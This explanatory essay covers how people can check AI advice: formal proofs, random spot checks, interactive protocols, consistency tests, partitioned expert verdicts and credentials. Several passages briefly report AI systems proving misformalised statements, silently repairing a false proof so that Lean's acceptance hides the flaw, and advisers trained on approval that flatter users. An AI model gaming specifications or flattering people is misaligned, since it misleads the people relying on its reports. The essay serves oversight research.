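Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and two months of checking by several mathematicians exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents later wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than anyone could read. But to know whether the theorem is true, a reader needs to read only its statement: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof uses only the standard axioms, and a tool called comparator confirmed that the statement matches the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main public library.

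A longer proof takes more computer time to check, but the statement it proves doesn't get harder to read. One independent kernel checks all of Mathlib in 37 minutes, according to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*. The Fermat proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, so at the same rate it would take at least three hours to check.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder for a reader to check. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, Axiom announced a complete Lean version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. One was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to use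 a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The classification theorem sorts finite simple groups into three general kinds (cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups and groups "of Lie type") and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The full statement is longer than this summary suggests, because "of Lie type" covers 16 infinite families and each exception needs its own definition. van Doorn (2019) gave an earlier formal statement, without a proof, in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, and had to define most of the exceptions individually. If someone defined one family so loosely that it included every simple group, the theorem would become trivial and the kernel would accept it. A reader who knows no group theory can check Fermat's statement herself, but she needs a specialist to check these definitions.

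For some results, the only check available is by machine. In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, publishing the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code and had "full confidence" in it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ran it on his computer, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. Sutherland expects mathematicians to spend years studying the proof.

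### Proving the wrong statement

An AI system that searches for any proof the kernel will accept may find one that depends on a mistake in the formal statement. The mathematician John Baez describes how Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, "solved" problem 480 on a list of questions by Paul Erdős. Someone had formalised the problem incorrectly, and that version had a trivial proof.

A correct formal theorem can also be weaker than the claim people attach to it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described the result as part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean-proved result establishes only a weak form of existence that the official description of the problem excludes. Checking the proof with Lean's kernel can't settle that dispute, which is about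 what the prize problem requires.

The written proof that accompanies a Lean proof needs a separate check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement with a false proof:

- The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.
- The false proof factorised this as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

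When asked for the argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might therefore have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about equations for fluid flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding estimate in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

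A reviewer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper, but one who wants to reuse the paper's estimate with four derivatives can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This worst-case result doesn't stop people from translating ordinary theorems successfully, but it means a reviewer can't expect a general-purpose checker for the translation like the kernel that checks the proof.

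### What a proof about software guarantees

Programmers usually look for bugs by running a program on many inputs, but testing can cover only a tiny share of the possibilities, while a proof can cover all of them. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported on a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude started from existing test programs, which feed data into a library through particular *entry points*, and turned them into formal statements. The proof assistant Rocq then checked the proofs.

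EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describe the conditions on these proofs.

| What one of the proofs covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check | Whether its output is correct |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
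| One entry point, used as in the test program | Other ways of using the library |
| Code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor | The same library compiled for another processor |
| A program that does one thing at a time | Programs that run several tasks at once |
| A mathematical model of the Linux operating system | Any differences between the model and a real computer |

A library that opens image files could therefore show the wrong picture every time and still satisfy its proof. But the guarantee is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to break into computers. The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

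The project avoided much of the difficulty of writing a formal statement because nearly everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. Other properties are harder to state. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

A certificate can also show which system gave the advice, rather than whether the advice is right. A company could advertise one AI model and answer questions with a cheaper one, and the customer would have no way to tell. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof of which model produced it. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 17 seconds. Generating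 replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per processor as generating them without, so few companies are likely to do it routinely yet. As source evidence, the proof lets a reviewer use the model's record to judge a reply, but the reply may still be wrong.

### Advice without a formal statement

Most medical, legal and policy advice has no agreed formal statement to prove. To formalise the oncologist's claim that the tablets are better for the patient than the infusion, someone has to decide what "better" means, including how to weigh a longer life against side effects and time off work. They also have to choose a time period and say how likely the benefit must be. The patient can supply some of the preferences this requires, but it takes an oncologist to turn them into a precise claim about drugs and tumours.

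A proof assistant could then check that the conclusion follows from the premises. This would help somewhat, because whoever writes the proof would have to state any hidden premises. For instance, the proof would fail without a line stating that the tablets don't react with the patient's other medicines. But somebody would still have to find out whether that line is true and whether her tumour has the mutation, because a proof assistant can't check either.

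Legal and policy advice has the same problems. "You would probably win in court" depends on what a judge will decide, and "This tax would help poor families" depends on how people respond to the tax and on what counts as help. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their theory.

Some rules are already close to being formal. Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The amount a family receives follows from written rules and a few facts about the household, so a program's result can be right or wrong in a way that a lawyer's forecast can't. But someone who understands the law still has to turn it into formal rules, and no later check would catch a mistake made at that stage.

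An AI adviser could write both the formal statement and the proof, but a patient who can't assess the advice in English is unlikely to assess it any better in Lean. She could ask a second oncologist to compare the two versions, but she would then be relying on that oncologist's judgment.

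## Checking parts of the advice

A reviewer can check parts of a piece of advice even when nobody can prove the whole. Suppose an AI system writes a long report recommending that a hospital switch its patients from an infusion to tablets. A manager with no medical training can't judge the recommendation, but she can look up a citation and see whether the source contains the figure the report attributes to it. This is a *local check*, a test of one small part of a claim or argument. She only has time to check some of the citations, so she picks them at random.

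If 10 per cent of a report's citations are wrong, checking 29 at random will find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time, because the chance that all 29 are correct is 0.9²⁹, or slightly under 5 per cent. That chance is almost the same whether the report has 500 citations or 5,000.

Suppose the report has 50 citations and only one is wrong. Checking ten at random gives the manager a 20 per cent chance of finding it. To be 95 per cent sure of finding it, she has to check 48. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find a single mistake, though they work well for detecting an adviser that is careless throughout.

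Whether 29 clean checks are enough depends on how the recommendation uses the citations. If it would stand even with a tenth of them wrong, the checks are reassuring, because she would probably have found an error if more than a tenth were wrong. But if the recommendation depends on one figure, such as the death rate on the tablets, she should check that figure first and then sample the rest. She may need a second adviser to tell her which figures are that important.

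She should also choose her sample after the report is finished, so that the adviser can't prepare for it. Even if every citation in the sample matches its source, the sources themselves may be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the report may have left out a trial.

### Random questions for one adviser

A reviewer can learn more from random checks if the adviser has to answer her questions. Suppose a pathologist says that two slides show different kinds of cell, but they look identical to the patient. The patient tosses a coin out of sight to choose a slide, holds it up, and asks which it is. If the slides are indistinguishable, the pathologist can only guess, and will get seven in a row right less than 1 per cent of the time. The patient can therefore become confident that there is a visible difference without seeing it, though not that the difference means what the pathologist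 says.

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. It has to be complete, meaning that an honest adviser can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that no adviser has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

In theory, a reviewer can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE by asking one adviser random questions, and debate can settle the same class of problems. But the standard method of questioning one adviser requires every step of the task to be expressed mathematically, which rules out steps such as "a lawyer would find this clause acceptable". Debate can handle such steps, but it needs two well-matched advisers, one of them truthful.

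Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single adviser is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the human judgments behind it were wrong. One version of their method, applied to a long contract, works roughly as follows:

1. The adviser goes through the whole contract and records a judgment on every clause.
2. It sends the reviewer a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change an entry later without being caught.
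3. It proves interactively that its conclusion follows from the recorded judgments.
4. The reviewer opens a few entries at random and asks a person whether those judgments are right.

Suppose the conclusion still holds if up to 1 per cent of the judgments are wrong. If more than that are wrong, about 300 random checks will find an error 95 per cent of the time, however long the contract is. The guarantee in this version covers only advisers with limited computing power, because an adviser with unlimited computing power could forge the fingerprint.

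Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method works for every task. If a conclusion depends on every judgment being right, somebody has to check them all, as in the case of the one bad citation among 50.

### A protocol for reviewers who make mistakes

Chen and colleagues treat the reviewer as a computer program that occasionally consults a person. Zhang and colleagues put a person in charge of the checks and allow for that person's mistakes. Their example is an AI system that claims its conference schedule has no conflicts.

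1. The reviewer fixes the claim and the records it refers to. She chooses δ, the highest chance of a false acceptance she will tolerate, and decides how many rounds she has time for. The adviser gives its opening argument.
2. She issues a challenge, for example by drawing one requirement at random from a complete list: "Can Lee attend both the keynote and the panel?"
3. The adviser responds by pointing to the two entries in the schedule.
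4. She checks the response against the records. If the keynote ends at 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and she rejects the claim.
5. If the check passes, she multiplies her evidence, which starts at 1, by 1/*q*. Here *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check.
6. She accepts the claim once her evidence reaches 1/δ. Until then she issues further challenges, and she rejects the claim if she runs out of rounds.

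She can also ask the adviser to explain something, but a plausible explanation adds no evidence and uses up a round. If the adviser changes its answer, the review starts again.

The value of *q* has to allow for the reviewer's own slips. If a false claim passes a properly executed check with probability *p*, and she executes the check properly with probability *c*, then

*q* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *p*)

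This assumes the worst about her slips, namely that a false claim passes whenever she makes one.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this protocol. The soundness theorem limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most δ, whatever strategy the adviser uses. Each check either wipes out the evidence for a false claim or multiplies it by 1/*q*. The chance of multiplying it is at most *q*, so the evidence does not grow on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best, where a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100.

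The completeness theorem is about true claims. Suppose *K* passed checks are enough to reach the threshold and the reviewer has time for them. If the adviser answers adequately with probability *a* in each round, and she checks the answer correctly with probability *c*, then

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*a* × *c*)ᴷ

The full theorem lets *a* and *c* vary from round to round. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent.

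Suppose *q* is 1/2 and the reviewer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of accepting a false claim. Her evidence doubles with each pass, reaching 64 after six passes and 128 after seven. She accepts after the seventh, because a false claim gets that far at most 0.8 per cent of the time. If she and the adviser together handle a true claim correctly in 98 per cent of rounds, it passes all seven rounds only about 87 per cent of the time (0.98⁷). To reject no more than 5 per cent of true claims, they would have to get 99.3 per cent of rounds right.

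Many real checks are much weaker than this. If a schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random will find the problem 1 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who does 90 per cent of checks correctly would need 332 of these random checks to keep false acceptances below 5 per cent, and over that many checks a correct schedule would almost certainly be rejected by mistake. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far better.

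A reviewer may follow up whatever looks suspicious, but these questions don't count in the theory, because nobody knows how often hunches would expose a false claim. If only a fifth of her questions are random draws, the number of passes she needs rises from 332 to 1,663.

### When small checks beat one large check

Dividing a review into small checks makes each one easier, but it also leaves less time for each and gives a true claim more chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues work out when the division is worthwhile. Let δ be the reviewer's limit on false acceptances and γ her limit on false rejections. A review with *n* small checks meets both limits if she executes each check correctly with a probability of at least the larger of

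(1 − δ^(1/*n*)) ÷ (1 − *p*) and (1 − γ)^(1/*n*) ÷ *a*

One comparison allows the same total effort for two ways of checking a product of two 20-by-20 matrices: multiplying the matrices again or running five rounds of Freivalds' check. The limits are 5 per cent for false acceptances and 10 per cent for false rejections.

| | Five small checks | One full multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability needed for each check | 98.9% | 95% |
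| Reliability assumed | at least 99.1% | 93.8% |
| Highest chance of a false acceptance | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Lowest chance of accepting a true claim | 91.1% | 93.8% |

The small checks work better here because the reviewer almost never gets one wrong, while she gets the full multiplication wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But Zhang and colleagues chose these reliability figures as an illustration. If they halve the mental effort they assume for the full multiplication, it meets both limits, and the reviewer accepts more true claims with it than with the small checks.

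Nobody has tested whether people can check this reliably. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used only language models, and the model acting as reviewer did not follow the prescribed checks or the threshold rule. On one set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 per cent of another model's wrong initial answers without revision and 67 per cent of its right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and only 25 per cent of the right ones, so the questions it asked were evidently no longer helping it tell them apart.

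### When each judge sees only one step

In an older experiment with human participants, William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested *factored evaluation*, in which each person judges one step of an argument without seeing the rest. If this worked, many people with little time or knowledge could together check an argument too long for any one of them to check alone.

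The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. Ought used "expert" to mean someone who had read a whole review. One expert made a claim about the review that was either clearly true or clearly false, then supported it with smaller claims and those with quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges then estimated, for example, how likely the original claim was if the smaller claims were all correct. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

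Without an argument, judges could not tell the 24 true claims from the 25 false ones. With arguments averaging about four steps, the best rule for combining their judgments accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones. But the researchers found that rule by trying many rules on the same data, and other rules did much worse.

| How the judgments of a step were combined | Probability needed to pass | Correct verdicts |
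|---|---|---|
| Roughly the lowest judgment | 29% | 67% |
| The 25th percentile | 50% | 59% |
| The median | 75% | 55% |

The verdict depended so heavily on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step. This disagreement does more harm when every step must pass. If judges accept each valid step 85 per cent of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes only 52 per cent of the time. A more lenient rule accepts more sound arguments but also more false claims, and judges already tended to believe what they read.

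Some flaws were also hard to see by looking only at a single step. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. Each smaller claim sounded relevant, including one that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. But none of them showed that the film's politics was the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer actually admired its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed and found that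 judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

Some of these problems came from the experiment's design. Letting the second expert write "nothing here shows that the politics was the reason" might have helped a lot. But a person who sees only one step will always struggle to notice what the whole argument lacks.

### Answers that have to fit together

A reviewer can also compare an adviser's answers with one another. If an adviser gives a 50 per cent chance that a drug will win approval next year and a 70 per cent chance that it won't, the two figures add up to 120 per cent instead of 100, so at least one of them is too high by 10 points or more. The reviewer can tell this without knowing anything about the drug, but she can't tell which figure is too high.

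Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this as a way to find mistakes in systems better than any human. Their tests of GPT-4's forecasts included:

- *Negation*: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100 per cent. They missed by more than 20 points in 10.9 per cent of pairs.
- *Rewording*: the same question in different words should get the same answer. The answers differed by more than 20 points for 12.5 per cent of questions.
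- *Order in time*: a forecast of how many people will have climbed Everest by a given year can't fall as the year gets later. Serious violations occurred in 16 per cent of cases.

Researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. A reviewer can see that this is absurd without knowing the right decision.

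The chess program Leela Chess Zero is a better test of the main idea because it plays better than any human. When there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating the board does not change who is winning. Yet in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions, rotating the board changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A beginner could recognise these mistakes but would rarely find one by chance. Deliberately searching for them found up to nine times as many.

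For forecasts, consistency can give an early indication of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy once outcomes are known. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. For example, suppose an adviser gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning and will buy bets at those odds. Someone can sell it a bet on each candidate for 60 cents that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, since only one candidate can win.

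More consistent models generally forecast better, but some consistency checks were much more informative than others. The most informative was whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equalled the chance of both. Failing this check had a correlation of 0.92 with worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation check, which tests whether the chances of A and not-A add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so models that failed it more on the news questions had a slight tendency to forecast better. Part of the overall pattern arises because stronger models are better at both staying consistent and forecasting.

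Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in predicting outcomes. Fluri and colleagues had earlier told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which cut serious negation failures from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent but raised rewording failures from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Training a model to pass a few consistency checks could therefore make those checks useless as a sign of accuracy, since a model can pass both the negation and rewording checks by answering 50 per cent to every question.

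An honest adviser can also pass these checks and be wrong, because the checks compare its answers only with each other. Suppose an oncologist mistakenly believes that a patient's tumour has a certain mutation. She says the tablets have an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of failing, and she gives the same figures however the patient words the question. Everything she says would be reasonable if the tumour had the mutation.

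In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes of this kind in language models. They asked each question 16 times and called a mistake *self-consistent* if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent mistakes than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, repeating a question will catch a shrinking share of models' errors as they improve.

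A detector that looked for disagreement among a model's answers did no better than chance on mistakes the model made consistently. That result was almost guaranteed, because consistent answers give the detector little disagreement to find. The more informative result is that the other methods, including one that used the model's internal activity, also did worse on these mistakes.

Asking a different model worked better. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave that answer on only 9.6 per cent. This is much less overlap than in the multiple-choice tests of shared errors, but those tests counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models here could write any answer.

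### Specialists who can only rule things out

When no specialist can pick the right answer, a cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate an adviser's accuracy from such verdicts. The method suits questions with *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field:

1. The adviser chooses an answer to every question.
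2. For each question, the reviewer picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in her field.
3. If the specialist says yes, the right answer is known and the reviewer can mark the adviser in the usual way.
4. If she says no, the reviewer notes whether the adviser had chosen the option she ruled out.

The "no" verdicts are enough for an estimate. Let *A* be the adviser's accuracy, and let *R* be the share of those questions on which the specialist ruled out the adviser's answer. When the adviser is right, this never happens. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to be ruling out any of them. So

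*R* = (1 − *A*) ÷ (*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *R*

Suppose there are four possible answers and specialists rule out the adviser's choice on 50 of 1,000 questions. Then *R* is 0.05 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85 per cent, plus or minus about 4 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. Choosing specialists at random guarantees this, so the formula works even if the adviser's mistakes are concentrated in one field. But if the hospital can only get a cardiologist, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if an adviser is right 85 per cent of the time and never wrongly diagnoses heart disease, the cardiologist would never rule out its answer, and the formula would give its accuracy as 100 per cent.

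The specialists also have to be right. If they fail to recognise 5 per cent of the cases in their own fields, they rule out some correct answers, and the estimate in the example falls from 85 to about 81 per cent.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the reviewer needs more verdicts. To match the precision of a single full answer, she needs 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A* verdicts, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the adviser's accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 85 per cent, she needs about 3.4. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 per cent, she needs 71.

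The researchers tested the method without specialists. They took questions with known answers and generated the "no" verdicts from the answer key, so every verdict was correct. With enough verdicts to match the precision of ordinary marking, the estimates for two small OpenAI models came within about four percentage points of the models' scores on the full key. On medical exam questions, for instance, the estimate was 90.6 per cent and the score on the full key was 92.7 per cent.

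The estimate describes the adviser's record, but a single verdict can also help one patient. If the cardiologist rules out the adviser's diagnosis, the patient knows it is wrong. If she rules out heart disease and the adviser had suggested something else, the chance that the adviser's diagnosis is right rises from 85 to about 89 per cent. To be certain, the patient would need every other specialist to rule out her own field as well, and the right diagnosis would have to be on the list.

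## Credentials, auditors and incentives

A patient who can't check her oncologist's advice about her tablets can rely on people who have already checked the oncologist. Years ago, examiners who could tell good answers from bad ones marked the oncologist's papers and watched her treat patients. The oncologist's certificate is a *credential*, a record of the examiners' judgment that the patient can use without repeating their work.

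A certificate is stronger evidence of competence when the examiners fail more of the incompetent candidates. Suppose 80 per cent of candidate oncologists are competent, and the examiners pass 95 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that an oncologist is competent from 80 to about 93 per cent. If the examiners pass everyone, the chance stays at 80 per cent, though the certificate looks the same.

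### Who vouches for the examiners?

The patient could ask about the college that appointed the examiners, and then about the officials who licensed the college, but at each step she would rely on another judgment she can't assess. Goldman traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

Scientists can escape this regress because they have opinions of their own to start from, whereas the patient has none about chemotherapy. Goldman describes Philip Kitcher's account, in which a scientist first rates colleagues by comparing their views with hers, then uses the views of those she rates highly to judge people she hasn't rated directly.

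Non-experts can also judge a chain of vouching by its visible results. Airline passengers can't assess an engineer's licence or the people who issued it, but they would notice if planes kept crashing. Cancer outcomes give the public much weaker evidence about doctors, because some patients die even with the best care.

### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees with Goldman that a novice should look at arguments, agreement, appraisals, interests and records. He thinks most people already do, but he argues that this evidence only lets a novice extend trust she already has. If one novice trusts the well-known universities and another trusts a rival set of institutions, each will trust the graduates of the institutions she already trusts. A novice would need expertise to find out which of them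 trusts the right people.

In long-running disputes, both sides have impressive credentials. Levy cites Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the "merchants of doubt", people who deliberately spread false accounts of scientific questions. Judging whether experts agree independently is no easier, because scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell how much reliance is too much.

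Novices also struggle to weigh experts' interests. Climate sceptics point out that many scientists need grants to pay their salaries. Tobacco companies funded research into real but rare causes of lung cancer, and an outsider could easily have mistaken it for ordinary science. Levy compares a novice who judges such matters to a virologist who makes claims about the economics of lockdowns. Philosophers call making judgments outside one's expertise *epistemic trespassing*. If experts are unreliable outside their own fields, a novice is unlikely to do better.

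Levy's argument works well for the disputes he has in mind, but those are the hard cases. As he says, when a simple check can settle a dispute, people have usually made it and the dispute has ended. Many simple checks do work. A patient who finds that her "oncologist" isn't in the medical register has avoided a serious mistake. Goldman's juror, choosing between two eyewitnesses, may learn that one of them was in another town at the time. Levy could rightly reply that the patient has only extended her trust to the register, but checking it was enough to protect her.

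His argument also applies less well to new advisers. Nobody has had years to make the easy checks on an AI model released last month, so knowing who tested it, and who paid them, may still help a reviewer decide how far to trust it.

Levy proposes changing novices' surroundings instead of teaching them to choose better, so that the signs they already rely on match reliability more closely. His precedent is commerce, where governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to guarantee quality when buyers no longer knew sellers personally. He concedes that doing the same for knowledge could give governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse.

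Research reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this approach works in markets where buyers can't easily see quality. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards for health care also changed patients' choices, but because patients relied on them, providers had a reason to improve their results by selecting the patients most likely to do well.

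### How much a biased adviser can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much the patient could learn from her oncologist's advice if she did know the oncologist's interests exactly.

In the simplest version of their model, the best dose for the patient is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the oncologist knows the number. The oncologist wants the patient to take 0.1 more than that, perhaps because a larger dose pays better. This 0.1 is the oncologist's *bias*. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the dose taken and the dose they wanted. What the oncologist says has no direct effect on either loss, and the patient can't check it.

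The oncologist can't credibly name an exact dose. If the patient believed the figure, the oncologist would add 0.1 to it. If the patient subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the oncologist would add 0.2.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the oncologist says only "low", meaning that the best dose is below 0.3, or "high", meaning that it is above 0.3. The patient takes the middle of the range she is told, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the best dose is exactly 0.3, the oncologist wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she doesn't care which message she sends. When the best dose is lower, she prefers the patient to take 0.15, and when it is higher, she prefers 0.65, so she has no reason to lie.

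If the dividing point is *a* and the bias is *b*, the two doses are *a*/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. Because of that indifference, *a* + *b* must lie halfway between them, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when *b* is 0.1.

More generally, an adviser can credibly send *N* different messages only if

2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* < 1

For a bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so two is the limit.

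| Bias | Most messages the adviser can credibly send |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

These are upper limits, because the patient may ignore everything the oncologist says, and then the oncologist has no reason to say anything informative.

With a bias of 0.1, the patient's average squared error is 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with the two messages. If she commits in advance to taking whatever dose the oncologist chooses, the error falls to 0.01, because the oncologist's preferred dose is always 0.1 too high. Trying to correct for a small, known bias can therefore produce larger errors than accepting it.

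The patient may not know what her oncologist wants. Suppose half of oncologists want the dose that is best for her, and the other half always want at least 0.6 more. In the most informative outcome, she can take any recommendation below about 0.59 literally, because only an honest oncologist would make it. She should treat every higher recommendation as 0.59, because oncologists who want more always ask for as much as they can get, and she can't tell their requests from honest recommendations of high doses. Advice is therefore more informative when it goes against the adviser's possible interest.

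To use this rule with an AI adviser, the patient would have to know what it might be trying to achieve, because otherwise she can't tell which of its recommendations go against its interest. Training on people's approval could make it tell her what she hopes to hear, while its developer's commercial interests could bias its advice in another way.

The model leaves out certificates, penalties and later inspection. Each can give an adviser a reason to be accurate even if its aims differ from the patient's.

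### When the buyer never finds out

Levy points out that if your new brake pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but you don't know whether you needed them. Economists call such a service a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Much medical, legal and technical advice is like this.

In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested four ways of protecting buyers in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Each buyer had either a minor or a major problem, both equally likely, and only the seller knew which. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. The major treatment solved either problem. Having the problem solved was worth 10 points to the buyer, who learned only whether it was solved. A seller could cheat by doing too little, by doing too much,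 or by charging for the major treatment and providing the minor one.

Without any protection, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment. It works half the time, so it brings in 5 points on average and costs 2, which leaves the two parties 3 points to share. They would have 3.2 points between them if they didn't trade, so in theory the market collapses. Honest treatment would give them 6 on average.

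| Protection | What it meant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller had to solve the problem | Much more efficient treatment |
| Verifiability | The seller could charge only for the treatment provided | At best a minor effect |
| Reputation | Buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds | Little effect |
| Competition | Buyers could compare prices and choose a seller | Lower prices and more trade, but no gain in efficiency without liability |

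The result for verifiability contradicts the theory. A seller who charges 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one earns 2 either way, so has no reason to recommend the wrong one. In theory, buyers favour sellers who price this way, so verifiability should have worked as well as liability.

Liability worked in an experiment where every buyer could see whether her problem was gone. But a patient whose cancer returns can't tell whether the advice was bad or she was unlucky, and a court may struggle to tell too. Someone with the right expertise has to investigate, which raises the question of who pays that person.

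### Auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with this system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half of the 473 plants moved to a new system with several changes:

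- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- an independent team measured some of the pollution again;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

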